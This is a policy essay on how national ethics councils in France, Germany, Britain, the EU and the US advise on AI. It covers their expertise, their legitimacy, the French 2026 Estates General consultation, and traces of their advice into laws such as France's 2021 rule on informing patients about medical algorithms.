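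### How ethics councils compare

Ethics councils were not designed to oversee AI. Doctors sit on nearly all of them, but the German Ethics Council wrote its long opinion on AI with no professor of computer science among its members. France's digital committee has much more of the relevant expertise because computer scientists hold several of its seats. But these bodies have no laboratories, and no company has promised them early access to its models.

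Part-time membership is probably a smaller problem than it looks. Members of an ethics council usually have other jobs and meet every month or two, but the EU's scientific panel also consists of outside experts who meet occasionally. The panel is supported by a permanent office that can turn a member's question into a legal demand to OpenAI, whereas members of the Greek commission rely on three scientific officers who cannot force a company to answer.

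Speed is a more serious problem. AI models solved the institute's easiest complete range in April 2026 and its hardest by the start of December. In that time, the median committee in the WHO survey would have met about five times and issued one report. The German opinion of 2023 took 29 months, and the British study of genomic prediction took more than three years. By the end of a project that long, the models that prompted it may no longer be on sale.

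Ethics councils can sometimes work quickly. The French pilot committee wrote its opinion on generative AI in four months, and the German council can use an accelerated procedure. Delay also does much more harm to advice about what the next model will be able to do than to advice about how people ought to treat each other. The pilot committee's 2021 warning about attachment to chatbots has held up much better than its 2023 remark that human-level AI was out of reach.

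A government could give its ethics council engineers and computers, but Stix (2021) suggests in *Foundations for the future* that building a new institution for AI may be quicker, cheaper and more effective than spending time and political goodwill on restructuring an old one. She also points out that new institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early mistakes last. The British institute, for example, started with security risks and may find it hard to take up other subjects later. Still, a council with a hundred engineers would in effect be a testing institute that also employed some philosophers, and it would have to recruit the same scarce people.

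### What a short course can teach

A cheaper remedy is to train councils' existing members. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* presents a course that Etienne Aucouturier and Alexei Grinbaum developed at the French atomic energy commission, CEA. Grinbaum also served on the French pilot committee. The course is for research ethics committees, which review individual studies, but members of national councils come from similar professions and probably have similar gaps in their knowledge.

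Members of research ethics committees in Europe and elsewhere have told researchers that they worry about their capacity to judge projects that combine medicine and AI. Members who do not understand the technology may also overestimate or underestimate how serious an ethical problem is. Aucouturier and Grinbaum add that a 2017 review covering 66 studies and 106 ethics courses included no targeted training on AI in health care. This is weaker evidence than the committee members' own worries, because few people would have expected such a course in 2017.

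The course lasts three hours. Participants receive a two-page checklist and a short glossary in advance. They spend the first hour on a lecture about how AI works and the ethical problems it raises, the second reviewing invented research projects in groups, and the third comparing their results. The checklist has eight parts. The first four cover what the AI does in the project, whether anyone can explain and reproduce its results, how the researchers handle the data, and whether the system treats some groups unfairly. The fifth covers hacking and misuse for biological weapons, and the sixth covers who supervises the system and answers for its errors. The seventh covers the traditional medical duties to do good, avoid harm and respect the patient's autonomy, and the eighth covers the wider effects on society and the environment.

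The glossary explains twelve terms. Some, such as "bias", will be familiar to a doctor or lawyer. Others come from machine learning, such as "adversarial attack" (an input designed to make a system fail) and "emergent capability" (roughly, an ability that appears as models grow without being specifically trained for).

One invented project is a coaching system for people who have had major depression. Another uses AI across a network of hospitals to detect breast cancer without collecting the patients' data in one place. In the third, which is the most relevant to frontier AI, researchers want to design drugs with a generative model that predicts how viruses could mutate and simulates hypothetical variants. The main concern is that someone could use these predictions to make a weapon, while explainability and the price of the resulting drugs rank lower. Participants have to pick out the serious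 concerns rather than list every possible one, because a checklist can otherwise become a formality. This exercise addresses the overlap between medicine and weapons, which both British ethics bodies left out of their plans.

The evidence that the course works is qualitative feedback from sessions in France and South Africa, which suggests that participants found the checklist useful but doesn't show that their reviews improved. Three hours should be enough for a philosopher to learn what a hallucination is and why a model's developers may be unable to explain its output, but it is not enough to learn how to judge whether a setup error undermines the Zero Energy result.

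For national councils, the study's advice on organisation may be more useful. Traditional committees review a plan before a project begins, but many problems with AI only become apparent during development and use. Aucouturier and Grinbaum therefore want committees to include specialists in AI ethics, who would stay in touch with the project team after the review, and to be able to consult AI experts when necessary. They warn that this would overburden committees that do not also get more resources, and most committees in the WHO survey do not get them.

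### What a test result leaves open

A well-trained council member who understood the Zero Energy report perfectly would know that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-kept network under favourable conditions. She would still not know whether OpenAI should have released it. The test results are compatible with releasing the model with safeguards, as the company did, waiting until defenders had time to prepare, or selling it only to security firms for the first few months.

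The choice also affects people differently. A security firm that uses the model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks benefits from an early release. A small hospital with old computers and no security team gains little from the model and may face more capable attackers. A better test would measure the danger to the hospital more precisely, but it would not establish how much danger the hospital should have to accept for other people's benefit, or who should pay if the safeguards fail.

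At present developers make most of these decisions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model "Critical", a category in its own safety framework. The institute, a public body, said that its own results supported the rating. OpenAI also decided that its safeguards made the release acceptable. It may have been right, but the public had no part in setting the threshold for that rating.

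The EU has not fully solved this either. Companies can sign its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, which the AI Office can then challenge.

Testers also make value judgements, though they may not call them that, when they decide which dangers deserve five months of work. The British government made one too when it took bias out of the institute's remit. In February 2026 several AI Office officials and independent experts argued in *Science* that evaluations should give meaningful information about risks without burdening developers excessively, according to MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article* (2026). How much burden is excessive depends on how bad the undetected risk would be and who would suffer from it. Engineers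 can estimate the burden, but they have no special authority on the other two questions.

An ethics council is better placed to discuss such questions, but only if it addresses them directly. The National Ethics Councils Forum's *Statement on Ethical Responsibility towards a Value-Based European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which participants from Europe's councils adopted in Copenhagen, declares that efficiency and market forces alone cannot guide digital technologies. Few people would disagree, but that principle would not help an official decide whether to restrict a model. A council that started from a specific test result could ask whether hospitals should get access to a dangerous model before the public does, or whether its developer should pay for damage when safeguards fail. To do so, it would need testers to explain their results early enough for its advice to be useful.

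### The European Group on Ethics and the scientific advisers

The EU has tried having ethicists and scientists write advice together. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) advises the European Commission much as a national council advises its government. It dates from 1991, and its mandate already covered AI because it includes science and new technologies in general. In 2018 it proposed nine ethical principles for AI and robotics. It works faster than most national councils, with at least four pieces of advice in 2026, and a separate support team gathers evidence for it. According to *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), one of these deals with AI that uses brain data and calls for a "systemic and anticipatory" approach to governing it.

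The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* is a joint statement that the EGE issued on 16 November 2026 with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a small panel of senior scientists who also advise the Commission. DG Humana (2026) reports in *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* that the Commission called the pairing unusual. But the same two groups had issued a joint statement on the Covid-19 pandemic in June 2020 with the epidemiologist Peter Piot. The European Commission (2020) welcomed that statement as advice in an emergency.

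The two groups argue that AI is exceptional in how fast it develops and how many parts of life it affects, and that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They made four main recommendations:

- The EU should not weaken its existing laws, and should implement and enforce the AI Act effectively.
- The pace of development and deployment should depend on the danger. Low-risk applications may move quickly, but deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.
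- Europe should be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them.
- Europe should build up a safety system with continuous monitoring, independent evaluations, incident reports, lessons from failures and near misses, and international cooperation.

This is much more practical than the Copenhagen statement. For example, an official could turn the recommendation on near misses into a reporting form, as aviation authorities did long ago. But the scientific advisers could probably have written most of it without the ethicists. The AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, and Britain has had a public body for independent evaluations since 2023. The call for independence from foreign developers combines honest testing, which is a matter of safety, with technological sovereignty, which is still at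 least partly about economics even though the ethicists signed.

The recommendation on reversibility is the best argument for the pairing, because it needs both kinds of knowledge. Engineers can identify which steps are difficult to undo, such as publishing a model for anyone to download or letting it run a power grid whose human operators then lose their skills. Ethicists can explain why such steps deserve extra caution even when their expected benefits are large, since the people who later suffer from a mistake will have no way to correct it. In the AI Act, reversibility is only one of several criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list. The advisers want it to influence how fast AI is developed and deployed.

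The statement's abstract does not specify a level of risk at which a developer should stop, or who should decide whether a deployment is too difficult to reverse. So the pairing added some substance, but it did not set the limit that testers need someone else to set.

DG Humana, a nonprofit that works on human dignity and technology, noticed another gap. The advisers want to protect "human agency", but this could mean the agency of the operator, the overseer or the person whom the system affects. DG Humana imagines a housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a computer's ranking of two hundred applicants, or twelve seconds for each. She can change any placement, so a human is formally in charge, but she cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no say. Her case is not a frontier risk, but the same thing could happen to an engineer who supervises a thousand AI agents.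 Testers could measure how many errors a person catches in twelve seconds. An ethics council should decide whether the applicants are owed a more careful check, and it would decide better with that measurement.

### What each task requires

The five tasks of oversight differ in the expertise, access and legal power that they need.

| Task | Expertise | Access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on values | Ethics, law, medicine and social science, plus a few members who can read a technical test report | Test results and briefings from testers before decisions fall due; testimony from the people affected | None, though a duty on government to reply would give the advice more weight |
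| Organising public deliberation | Recruiting a balanced panel, leading discussions, explaining the technology plainly | Citizens with time to take part; experts willing to answer their questions | None, but a legal duty to hold debates protects them from neglect |
| Drafting rules | Legislative drafting, knowledge of the field, technical advice | Draft bills at an early stage; evidence from regulators, companies and users | A formal right to comment or a seat on the drafting committee |
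| Testing systems | Machine learning, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Models before release, including versions without safeguards; large amounts of computing power | A right to demand the model, or else the developer's consent |
| Enforcing rules | Investigators, lawyers and engineers | Company documents, training data, incident reports and, where necessary, source code | Powers to inspect, order changes, restrict or withdraw a system, and impose fines |

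## What gives an ethics council the right to speak for the public?

An ethics council could advise a government on how much danger people should accept from a new AI model. But nobody elected its members, and the danger would fall on people who have never heard of them, so the council needs another reason for its views to count. Councils have justified their role by their expertise, independence, balanced membership, fair reasoning and consultation with citizens. Most of these are harder for a council to claim on AI than on medicine.

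### How bioethics bodies justify themselves

In *Bioethics as a Governance Practice*, Montgomery (2016) suggests looking at what bioethics institutions do as well as at the quality of their philosophy. He is a law professor writing from his own experience of British institutions. In his account, people in a pluralist society disagree deeply about matters such as embryo research, but the government still has to choose a policy. Committees and commissions mediate the disagreement, find enough consensus for a decision, and maintain public confidence in science.

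Montgomery applies the legal idea of jurisdiction to bioethics. Somebody has to decide which questions count as bioethical, who has authority over them, and on what terms. How a body gained its authority is a separate question from whether it deserves it. A Greek bioethics commission, for example, acquired authority to advise on technology in general under a 2021 law, but the law cannot make doctors and lawyers good judges of AI.

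He also lists four stories that people tell to justify these institutions. One is that they respond to scandal, as the first American commission did after Tuskegee. AI has had scandals too, but regulators are better placed to respond. A letter from an ethics council would not have had the effect of the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Another story is that ethics bodies restrain irresponsible science. This is more believable in medicine, where universities and hospitals have reasons to listen, than in AI companies that need neither public grants nor a hospital's permission.

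The remaining two stories concern disagreement, and they apply to AI much better. Ethics bodies include people with different moral views, but they also resist the relativist idea that all opinions count equally. These aims are in some tension, because a poll would collect opinions better than a council could, but a council that only ranked arguments would have no reason to include anyone except good philosophers.

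Montgomery also argues that existing practice amounts to a policy, so anyone who wants to change it carries the burden of proof. France bans genetic tests bought without a prescription, so the companies that sell them have to argue for a change in the law. This matters for AI because companies usually release a product first, and millions of people may be using it by the time a council considers it. The council then has to argue for a restriction, which puts it in a weaker position even if its arguments are just as good.

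### Expertise, independence and balance

Most councils have expertise in ethics but lack technical expertise in AI, and it is not obvious that expertise in ethics entitles them to decide anything. Montgomery recalls that Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired Britain's inquiry into embryo research in the 1980s, resisted the idea that philosophical expertise should determine public policy. Leon Kass, who chaired the bioethics council that President George W. Bush created in 2001, saw it as "a Council on bioethics, not a Council of bioethicists", according to The New Atlantis' *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Neither of these leading figures in the field thought that ethicists should have the last word. Training in ethics helps people notice a bad argument, but it does not authorise them to choose between two defensible values for everyone else.

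Ethics councils are usually only partly independent. In France the head of state names the CCNE's president. On 4 December 2026 the Élysée announced that President Macron planned to appoint Hervé Chneiweiss, a neurobiologist, on the Prime Minister's proposal. *Hervé Chneiweiss, prochain président du CCNE ?* (2026), from the French bioethics news site Gènéthique, calls this a choice of continuity. On AI, governments also have an economic interest in a council's advice because they want a successful AI industry. Engineers who join a council, like outside evaluators of AI, will often have worked for the companies concerned. Medicine has a similar problem with drug companies, but it has had much longer to work out how members should declare their interests.

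Balanced membership works only if someone knows which differences need balancing. *Anything new under the sun?* (Casiraghi, 2023), a history of ethics bodies, notes that the American commission of 1974 had five scientists and six non-scientists, including theologians. That made sense when the main worry was scientists' power over their subjects. People divide over embryos largely along religious and philosophical lines, so the French practice of giving seats to the main spiritual traditions is reasonable. Over AI, people also divide according to whether they sell it, whether it threatens their job, and whether they worry more about discrimination now or a loss of control later. The Greek, French, German and British councils do not reserve seats along these lines. France's CCNE has six association representatives among its 45 members, and they speak mainly for patients and families.

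Fair reasoning transfers to AI more easily. Jean-François Delfraissy, the CCNE's president, told an Assemblée nationale hearing that his committee's job was to set out the questions, listen to the arguments, and then take a position or decline to. He said its job was not to say what good and evil are. The CCNE (2024) describes a method that tests claims of progress against values and against the clearest possible estimate of benefits and risks. Under this method, members should consider whether many people could share the benefits, and should count risks to future generations and other living things. An engineer could accept all of this. The practical obstacle is that AI companies hold much of the evidence on benefits and risks.

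Published disagreement is probably the best sign that a council has reasoned fairly. Bush's council agreed unanimously in 2002 that nobody should clone humans to produce children. It split on cloning for medical research, with seven members in favour and ten against. Individual members could explain their reasons in the report, so readers could see where the difficulty lay. Informed people disagree about AI on both facts and values, so a council that was always unanimous about it would be slightly suspicious.

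### The Estates General of 2026

Unlike the other grounds, consultation is meant to put the council in contact with the people it claims to speak for. The most developed example is the French Estates General, which must take place at least every five years, even if the government proposes no reform of the bioethics law. The CCNE must then publish a report on the opinions it heard, and it may add its own opinion.

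The latest Estates General ran from 21 January to 25 May 2026. The CCNE's *Rapport de synthèse* (2026) counts about 330 events across the country, from lectures to film screenings followed by debate, with about 20,000 participants. Sixteen regional ethics centres organised most of the events. The CCNE also held 118 hearings with learned societies, patients' associations, and religious and philosophical movements, received more than 350 written contributions, and ran eight closed seminars for about a thousand experts. AI and health was one of ten themes, alongside older subjects such as genetics, procreation and organ donation.

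AI accounted for a moderate share of this activity. The regional centres summarised 258 events, of which 30 were on digital technology and AI, with 2,151 participants. Twenty-two hearings dealt with the subject, compared with 54 on procreation. Future doctors and nurses may have been heavily represented, because 39 of the 57 events for university students were for health students. Medical students have a personal interest in whether a machine should replace doctors, though it is still sensible to ask them.

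### What participants said about AI

Participants were broadly in favour of AI in medicine. They expected faster and better diagnosis, and fewer mistakes caused by tired or hurried doctors. Nearly all made their support conditional on health professionals keeping strict control of medical decisions. Their greatest fear was that care would lose human contact, listening and trust. They accepted AI in the health system as a whole more readily than in their own consultations. Many thought that patients should have to give explicit consent. Most expected AI to widen inequalities between well-equipped and poorly equipped hospitals, and between people who are comfortable online and those who are not. Some wanted rapid adoption, while others wanted strict precaution.

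The findings about young people are more surprising, and a committee of professors would have had trouble reaching them from its own experience. Secondary-school pupils had strong reservations about chatbots for mental health, and those who had used them had the strongest. They thought a chatbot could make someone feel safe and supported while worsening their distress. The ethics centre for Provence and Corsica ran workshops with the data protection authority for people aged 10 to 25, who worried about losing their critical thinking and about opaque algorithms that determine what they see. Some wanted to ban certain uses of AI for the youngest.

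The demand for human control is less informative. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in 2018 that participants in the previous Estates General already feared that machines would replace human relationships. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing that year complained that the regional debates had merely stated the obvious. That was harsh, but the demand does not settle difficult cases, such as what a hospital should do if doctors who overrule a program make more mistakes than the program does alone.

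The hearings were more specific. Several associations reported that patients increasingly receive results from scans and other examinations unchecked by any professional. One institution wanted patients to have a right to a decision made without AI. But organisations also have interests. A learned society asked the government to let only dermatologists and the clinics where they work buy systems that map a patient's skin. It had respectable reasons, since studies of AI skin checks mostly use standardised images and the devices usually examine one selected spot. But the rule would also protect dermatologists from competition, for instance from pharmacists. The hearings excluded adversarial debate, so no opponent was present to point this out.

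### Thirty citizens and two other questions

The most careful part of the consultation did not cover AI. The Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), an assembly that represents unions, employers and associations and advises the government, convened a panel of 30 volunteers from mainland France, aged 21 to 78 and chosen by lot. They met for nine days between February and April. CESE's *Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique* (2026) gives their answers to two questions: whether France should let people buy genetic tests freely, and how far doctors should go in treating patients.

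On genetic tests, the panel heard from experts. Members then formed groups by opinion and challenged one another's proposals, and some changed their minds. In the end, 20 of 28 wanted to legalise ancestry tests but keep the ban on medical tests without a prescription. Their conditions were that the state certify the companies and that customers take the test in a pharmacy or laboratory, prove their identity, and sign a form stating which results they wanted. The minorities set out their own cases in the same document.

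A member of parliament could turn most of this into a bill, but could not do the same with a general wish for human control. A panel on AI could have been equally specific about, for example, whether a chatbot may provide therapy without a professional. The British study of genomic prediction consulted a panel on AI although no law required it. France had both the legal duty and a panel, but asked the panel about a different subject.

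The panel had weaknesses too. It included nobody from the overseas territories, although their health was one of the ten themes. The CESE, which had organised the panel, adopted its own opinion on genetic tests in April 2026 and reached the same conclusion as the panel. Both may have found the same evidence convincing, but it is hard to tell how independent the panel's view was. The independent guarantor who observed the process called the panel a significant advance, but still under construction.

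The CCNE does not claim that any of this measures public opinion. In 2018 Delfraissy admitted that activists had monopolised the discussion of some themes, such as procreation, and that the debates had not reached enough people in rural France and the suburbs. The CCNE (2026) warned again that participants were not representative of the population. A technology company could easily dominate a debate on AI in the same way, since it has far more money than most campaigners and could fill thirty small meetings with its supporters. Written contributions are even easier to manufacture, because a chatbot can produce them in seconds. The CCNE states that it did not rely on AI for its report, but it has no such assurance about the contributions it received.

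This kind of consultation gives a council better arguments and knowledge of experiences its members have not had, but 20,000 self-selected people cannot authorise it to speak for a country of nearly 70 million.

### Opinion 153

The CCNE told an Assemblée nationale hearing in 2026 that its role in the debates was very neutral and it would take its own positions afterwards. It did so in December in Opinion 153, on bioethical questions for future generations, which it calls a "compass" for the next bioethics law. According to the CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), the opinion's two main themes are continued ethical questioning of scientific progress and what determines people's health outside medicine.

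The CCNE lists AI and digital tools among the influences on the health of present and future generations, along with climate, the environment, food and financial constraints. It recommends that France assess the risks of these influences and develop prevention strategies. It thinks the country has invested little in prevention so far.

Treating AI as a public health problem, like air pollution, goes well beyond regulating it as a medical tool. Rules for diagnostic software protect a patient who encounters it in a hospital and can, at least in principle, refuse it. Polluted air affects people who never agreed to breathe it, and governments normally deal with it at the source. If AI influences health in a similar way, a teenager's conversations with a chatbot at home are a matter for public health even though no doctor is involved. The workshops with young people give this approach some support.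 But preventing harm could mean anything from school lessons to a ban on certain designs, and people who agree on the aim will disagree about the means.

The CCNE does not simply adopt what it hears. After the 2018 debates, it presented about fifty proposals. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE dit oui à la PMA et aux diagnostics prénataux* found few surprises on procreation, since the committee still supported assisted reproduction for single women and female couples, as it had in June 2017. The 2026 opinion drew immediate criticism. The headline of Gènéthique's *Après les Etats généraux de la bioéthique, le CCNE rend son avis* (2026) quotes a judgement that the committee's thinking is unfinished and its recommendations do not fit its long-term vocation. The site filed the article under embryos, prenatal diagnosis and assisted reproduction, so AI was evidently not the main complaint.

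A council can hardly claim authority from having listened to the public if it never changes its mind, though it could not give considered advice if it did so after every round of meetings. The CCNE at least publishes the citizens' views and its own in separate documents, so anyone can compare them.

### Ethics in place of politics

Critics of ethics councils also argue, more fundamentally, that calling a dispute "ethical" can take it away from the people who should decide it. A minister who has referred facial recognition to a council can tell parliament to wait. Months later, the council may produce a list of principles that nobody opposes, with little about who gains and who loses. Companies can benefit too, because an industry with ethical guidelines and an ethics board can argue that it does not need a law, a practice critics call "ethics washing".

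Casiraghi offers historical evidence for the objection. According to the usual account, governments create ethics bodies because technology develops quickly and brings unpredictable risks. He draws on historians and sociologists of science who think governments also used these bodies to gain control over research or reduce public opposition. In the early 1990s, for instance, the European Commission wanted a competitive biotechnology industry, but many citizens and member states resisted it. In 1991 the Commission set up a group of six advisers on the ethics of biotechnology.

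Casiraghi thinks the turn to ethics helped the Commission in two ways. Officials were presenting the risks of biotechnology as a matter of objective science, and a separate discussion of ethics gave people a place to raise their other worries. It also let the EU address moral questions that normally belong to member states, without making the states agree on them. One study he cites describes ethics as a "social lubricant". A Green member of the European Parliament wrote in 1992 that many public-interest groups saw the advisers as a "tranquilizer pill for public opinion". The Parliament later complained that the group paid too much attention to the interests of research and that nobody had consulted Parliament on the appointments. These criticisms contributed to the group's replacement in 1997 by the European Group on Ethics. The new group has a wider remit, but that does not resolve either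 complaint.

Casiraghi sees the same assumptions in AI ethics, where officials often treat rapid development as inevitable or necessary and limit ethics to managing the risks. For example, before summarising what citizens said about AI in health, the French report of 2026 states that refusing this development because of its risks "would be contrary to ethics", since patients already benefit. That may well be right, but it is a conclusion, and the CCNE had promised a neutral summary. On the same page, the drafters also asked whether society should stop treating technology as sacred.

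The objection has good replies. Ethics bodies can ask for stricter laws than legislators will adopt, as the French pilot committee did for generative AI. And without a council, a company often makes the decision privately, with no debate in parliament. A council that questioned OpenAI's own threshold for critical danger would bring the issue into politics.

M. Anthony Mills argues in The New Atlantis that regulation can narrow the debate as well. Federal agencies, in his view, discuss how to deploy a technology safely and fairly but rarely ask whether its purposes are worth pursuing. A council could ask that question, and voters might then take it up.

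The objection is weakest where a vote follows the advice. France revised its bioethics laws in 2004, 2011 and 2021, so members of parliament know they will eventually have to take a position of their own. General-purpose AI has no such schedule, and a government could refer it to an ethics committee indefinitely. The objection is strongest where a council may discuss only the conditions for using a technology, because the main political decision has already been made without the council.

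### Commissions that end with a president

Permanence also affects a council's authority. The CCNE has outlasted presidents of the left and the right, while the more recent American commissions each ended with the administration of the president they served. Barack Obama's incoming administration thought the aversion to consensus in Bush's council was impractical, and Obama replaced the council with his own commission. No president since has set up another, so the federal government had no such body when Covid-19 arrived or when ChatGPT was released.

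The American practice is arguably more democratic, since voters choose the president, who appoints the council. But a council appointed by one president looks like that president's council. Some critics, particularly on the left, accused Bush's council of imposing "theocratic" views, although it published its disagreements more openly than most councils. Others said it had too little technical expertise and too much groupthink. A permanent body has to remain acceptable to later governments, which gives it some protection against both criticisms.

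In November 2023 Mills proposed a presidential council on AI ethics, modelled on Bush's. It would advise but not regulate, and would be open about its disagreements. Its members would include people who build AI and experts in computer science, mathematics, philosophy and psychology. Mills expected criticism mainly from people who wanted the government to act more forcefully against AI. His proposal did not address the risk that a council created by one president's order can disappear under the next.

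Mills now leads a private version. In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favours free markets, launched a Council on AI Ethics. Its 19 members include theologians, lawyers, philosophers and an Air Force lieutenant colonel. Only one, Walter Scheirer, is listed as a professor of computer science, and none lists a post at an AI company, so the council is less technical than the one Mills had proposed. Three members, including Mills, work at AEI.

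In *Off-Loading Ourselves*, the council's founding statement, Boyd, Drexel and Elmore argue that other councils concentrate on practical issues such as job losses, bias and the trade-off between speed and safety. They want to start by asking, "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" It is a good question, but it won't much help an official who has to make a decision this month.

A new president cannot close a private council, and the council does not need a minister's permission to choose a subject. But no agency has to send it information, and it has no duty to consult anyone. Its members speak only for themselves, so they do not claim to represent the public. If AEI lost interest, the council would probably end, and no law would require anyone to replace it.

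## How often does the advice of ethics councils change the law?

Ethics councils can only persuade, and governments mostly do not have to tell them whether they succeeded. Anyone who wants to know how much a council influences the law has to infer it. It proves little that a law followed an opinion, because ministers hear the same arguments from doctors, courts, companies and their own officials. Four tests help:

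- Timing: the council gave its advice before legislators had settled the rule.
- Match: the rule resembles the advice in some specific way, beyond a shared wish for safety or fairness.
- Citation: the people who drafted or debated the rule referred to the advice.
- Counterfactual: without the advice, the rule would probably not exist or would look different.

Whether the law would have changed without the council's advice matters most and is the hardest thing to establish. Citation is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because a minister who has already decided has every reason to quote a respected committee that agrees. An official can also take an idea from an opinion without citing it. The tests miss some influence, such as when a minister quietly drops a bill after reading an opinion.

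Nobody has a reliable figure for how often advice passes these tests. Some committees in the WHO survey made no recommendations in 2017, so they had no advice from that year that could pass.

### What advisers and officials report

The best recent evidence on how governments use ethics advice comes from interviews reported in *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems* (Pykett, Antanavičiūte and colleagues, 2026). The researchers listed 182 people in Australia, Germany and the UK who had sat on public ethics bodies, advised governments on ethical questions or, as civil servants, sought such advice. In 2024 they interviewed the 60 who replied.

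The German Ethics Council has the clearest legal position of any body in the study, but one German civil servant said, "we are not obliged to follow the advice". Officials note and evaluate it. The same civil servant also described a less direct influence. The Ethics Council wrote about big data and health in abstract terms, and the expert council that advises on the German health system could then turn this into practical proposals. Any resulting law would probably cite the expert council.

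Interviewees in Britain complained that there were too many advisers. One called the system "an ecosystem with nobody in command", and policymakers found it hard to know whom to ask. Some members of British committees got their seats through personal contacts. A British adviser warned of "ethics shopping", in which officials go to the committees they already know, and an Australian had met public bodies that wanted a rubber stamp.

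Pykett and colleagues conclude from such accounts that some committees give up independence to gain influence. The evidence for this is thin. The accounts show that closeness to government brings committees work, but not that it brings influence, because a committee that approves what a department had already planned changes nothing.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Embedding ethics in policymaking* (2026) lists the three main barriers that the interviewers identified: policymakers work fast, people disagree about which ethical considerations matter most, and advice has no regular route into policy. Councils that publish their members' dissent may earn public trust, but officials with deadlines find that dissent harder to use.

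Even advice that a government has asked for can fail if it has no route into policy. During the pandemic Britain, which has no official national ethics committee, set up an ethics advisory board for its Covid-19 contact-tracing app. The philosopher James Wilson uses the short-lived board to show how difficult it is to turn ethical advice into policy. Pykett and colleagues cite research that found the app's developers had not made ethical deliberation part of their daily decisions.

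The interviews are limited evidence about law. Two thirds of the people on the lists did not take part, and those who did were describing their own usefulness or that of people they had hired. The Nuffield Council is a co-investigator on the project, and one of the researchers spent a year on secondment there. The main limit is that the researchers did not trace any recommendation into a statute, which would require studying particular laws closely.

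### France: telling patients about AI

The CCNE's advice on medical AI is the easiest to trace, because French bills come with a long impact study in which the government explains its choices.

In *Avis 129*, its September 2018 contribution to the review of the bioethics law, the CCNE asked legislators to add as few new rules on digital health as possible, but it proposed two. The first was a "human guarantee", which meant regular checks on what algorithms recommend, a second opinion from a human doctor on request, and final control by the health professional. The second would require doctors to tell patients beforehand when they use an algorithm to help with a medical decision. The CCNE noted that the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, already required public authorities to give such notice when they base a decision about a person on an algorithm.

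The government put an article on AI in its bioethics bill of July 2019. Its impact study, *Étude d’impact, projet de loi relatif à la bioéthique* (Assemblée nationale, 2019), cites *Avis 129* and *Avis 130*, the CCNE's May 2019 opinion on big data and health. The government accepted that a professional should give patients the results and tell them about the algorithm. It refused three other requests. It said regular checks belonged in the certification of medical devices and existing telemedicine rules already allowed a second opinion. It also said a separate consent procedure would be impractical, because AI was spreading so quickly through medicine, and might strengthen the impression that these tools escape human control.

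Parliament then worked on the bill for two years. The rapporteur, the member who steers the text through the chamber, reworded the article twice. *Amendement n° 1469* (Berta, 2020) made the professional who decides to use the algorithm responsible for ensuring that the patient knows about it beforehand. *Amendement n° 1042* (Berta, 2021) kept this duty but deleted a sentence that barred medical decisions based on an algorithm alone. An Assemblée nationale amendment on the patient's free and informed consent to the use of algorithms, proposed by an association of LGBT groups, fell in the same round.

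The result is Article 17 of *Loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021), which added Article L. 4001-3 to the public health code. It covers medical devices whose algorithms have learned from massive data. A professional who uses one must make sure the patient has been informed and, where relevant, told what the device concluded. The final text dropped the word "beforehand." Professionals must have access to the patient's data and the results, and designers must make sure users can understand how the system works. The article sets no penalty of its own, and it leaves the health minister to specify the types of device and how professionals may use them.

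Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* reports that the law enshrines the human guarantee, which a lawyer summarises as keeping humans in control of the machine. But the relevant article of the law contains neither that phrase nor a rule on who has final control. A doctor who told her patient about the software would comply even if she then followed its output without question.

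*Avis 129* came before the law, and the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, also listed it among the preparatory work. Parliament adopted the duty to inform patients but dropped human control of medical decisions, even though that proposal had support beyond the CCNE. The Conseil d'État had recommended banning diagnosis by AI alone in a study it delivered two months before the CCNE published its opinion, a parliamentary inquiry proposed a human guarantee in January 2019, and EU data protection law already restricted fully automated decisions. In the impact study's survey of earlier proposals, only the CCNE asked for patients to be informed. The CCNE therefore probably did influence the law, though only on a small rule.

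It helped that there was little dispute over the subject. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Derrière la PMA se cache l’IA*, members tabled about ten amendments to the AI article in the bill's third round in the Assemblée nationale, out of 1,844 in total. AI had also drawn little interest in the 2018 public debates, where 4,152 people took part online on AI and 17,559 on procreation, a speaker told the Assemblée nationale. The same law opened assisted reproduction to single women and female couples, as the CCNE had recommended. But Emmanuel Macron had supported this as a candidate in 2017, so the committee's influence there is much harder to isolate.

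Article 18 of the 2021 law, a neighbouring article that does not concern AI, is a useful comparison. Since 2011, French law had allowed experts to use brain imaging in court without specifying the type. In 2012 and again in 2018, the CCNE objected to the use in court of functional MRI, which shows which parts of the brain are active and which some people hoped would work as a lie detector. The government quoted the objection in its impact study, and Article 18 excludes functional imaging from expert evidence in court. The CCNE had also opposed its use by insurers, and the article extends the criminal law on discrimination by insurers to brain-imaging data. The advice on court evidence concerned one technique in one setting, and legislators could adopt it by adding a few words, whereas the human guarantee had three components and needed an institution to run each of them.

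### Germany: five levels of risk and a philosophical opinion

The Data Ethics Commission, Germany's temporary advisory body of 2018 and 2019, published its five levels of risk in October 2019. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the German advice came early enough to have influenced it.

The AI Act partly matches the German commission's scale. It effectively has four levels: banned uses, high-risk uses, uses that only require openness (such as telling people that they are talking to a machine), and everything else. Both scales leave harmless systems alone and ban the worst, but the German commission divided the middle into more levels and gave authorities a larger role there. Under the AI Act, developers check most high-risk systems themselves before selling them, and supervisors have no live interface like the one in the German proposal.

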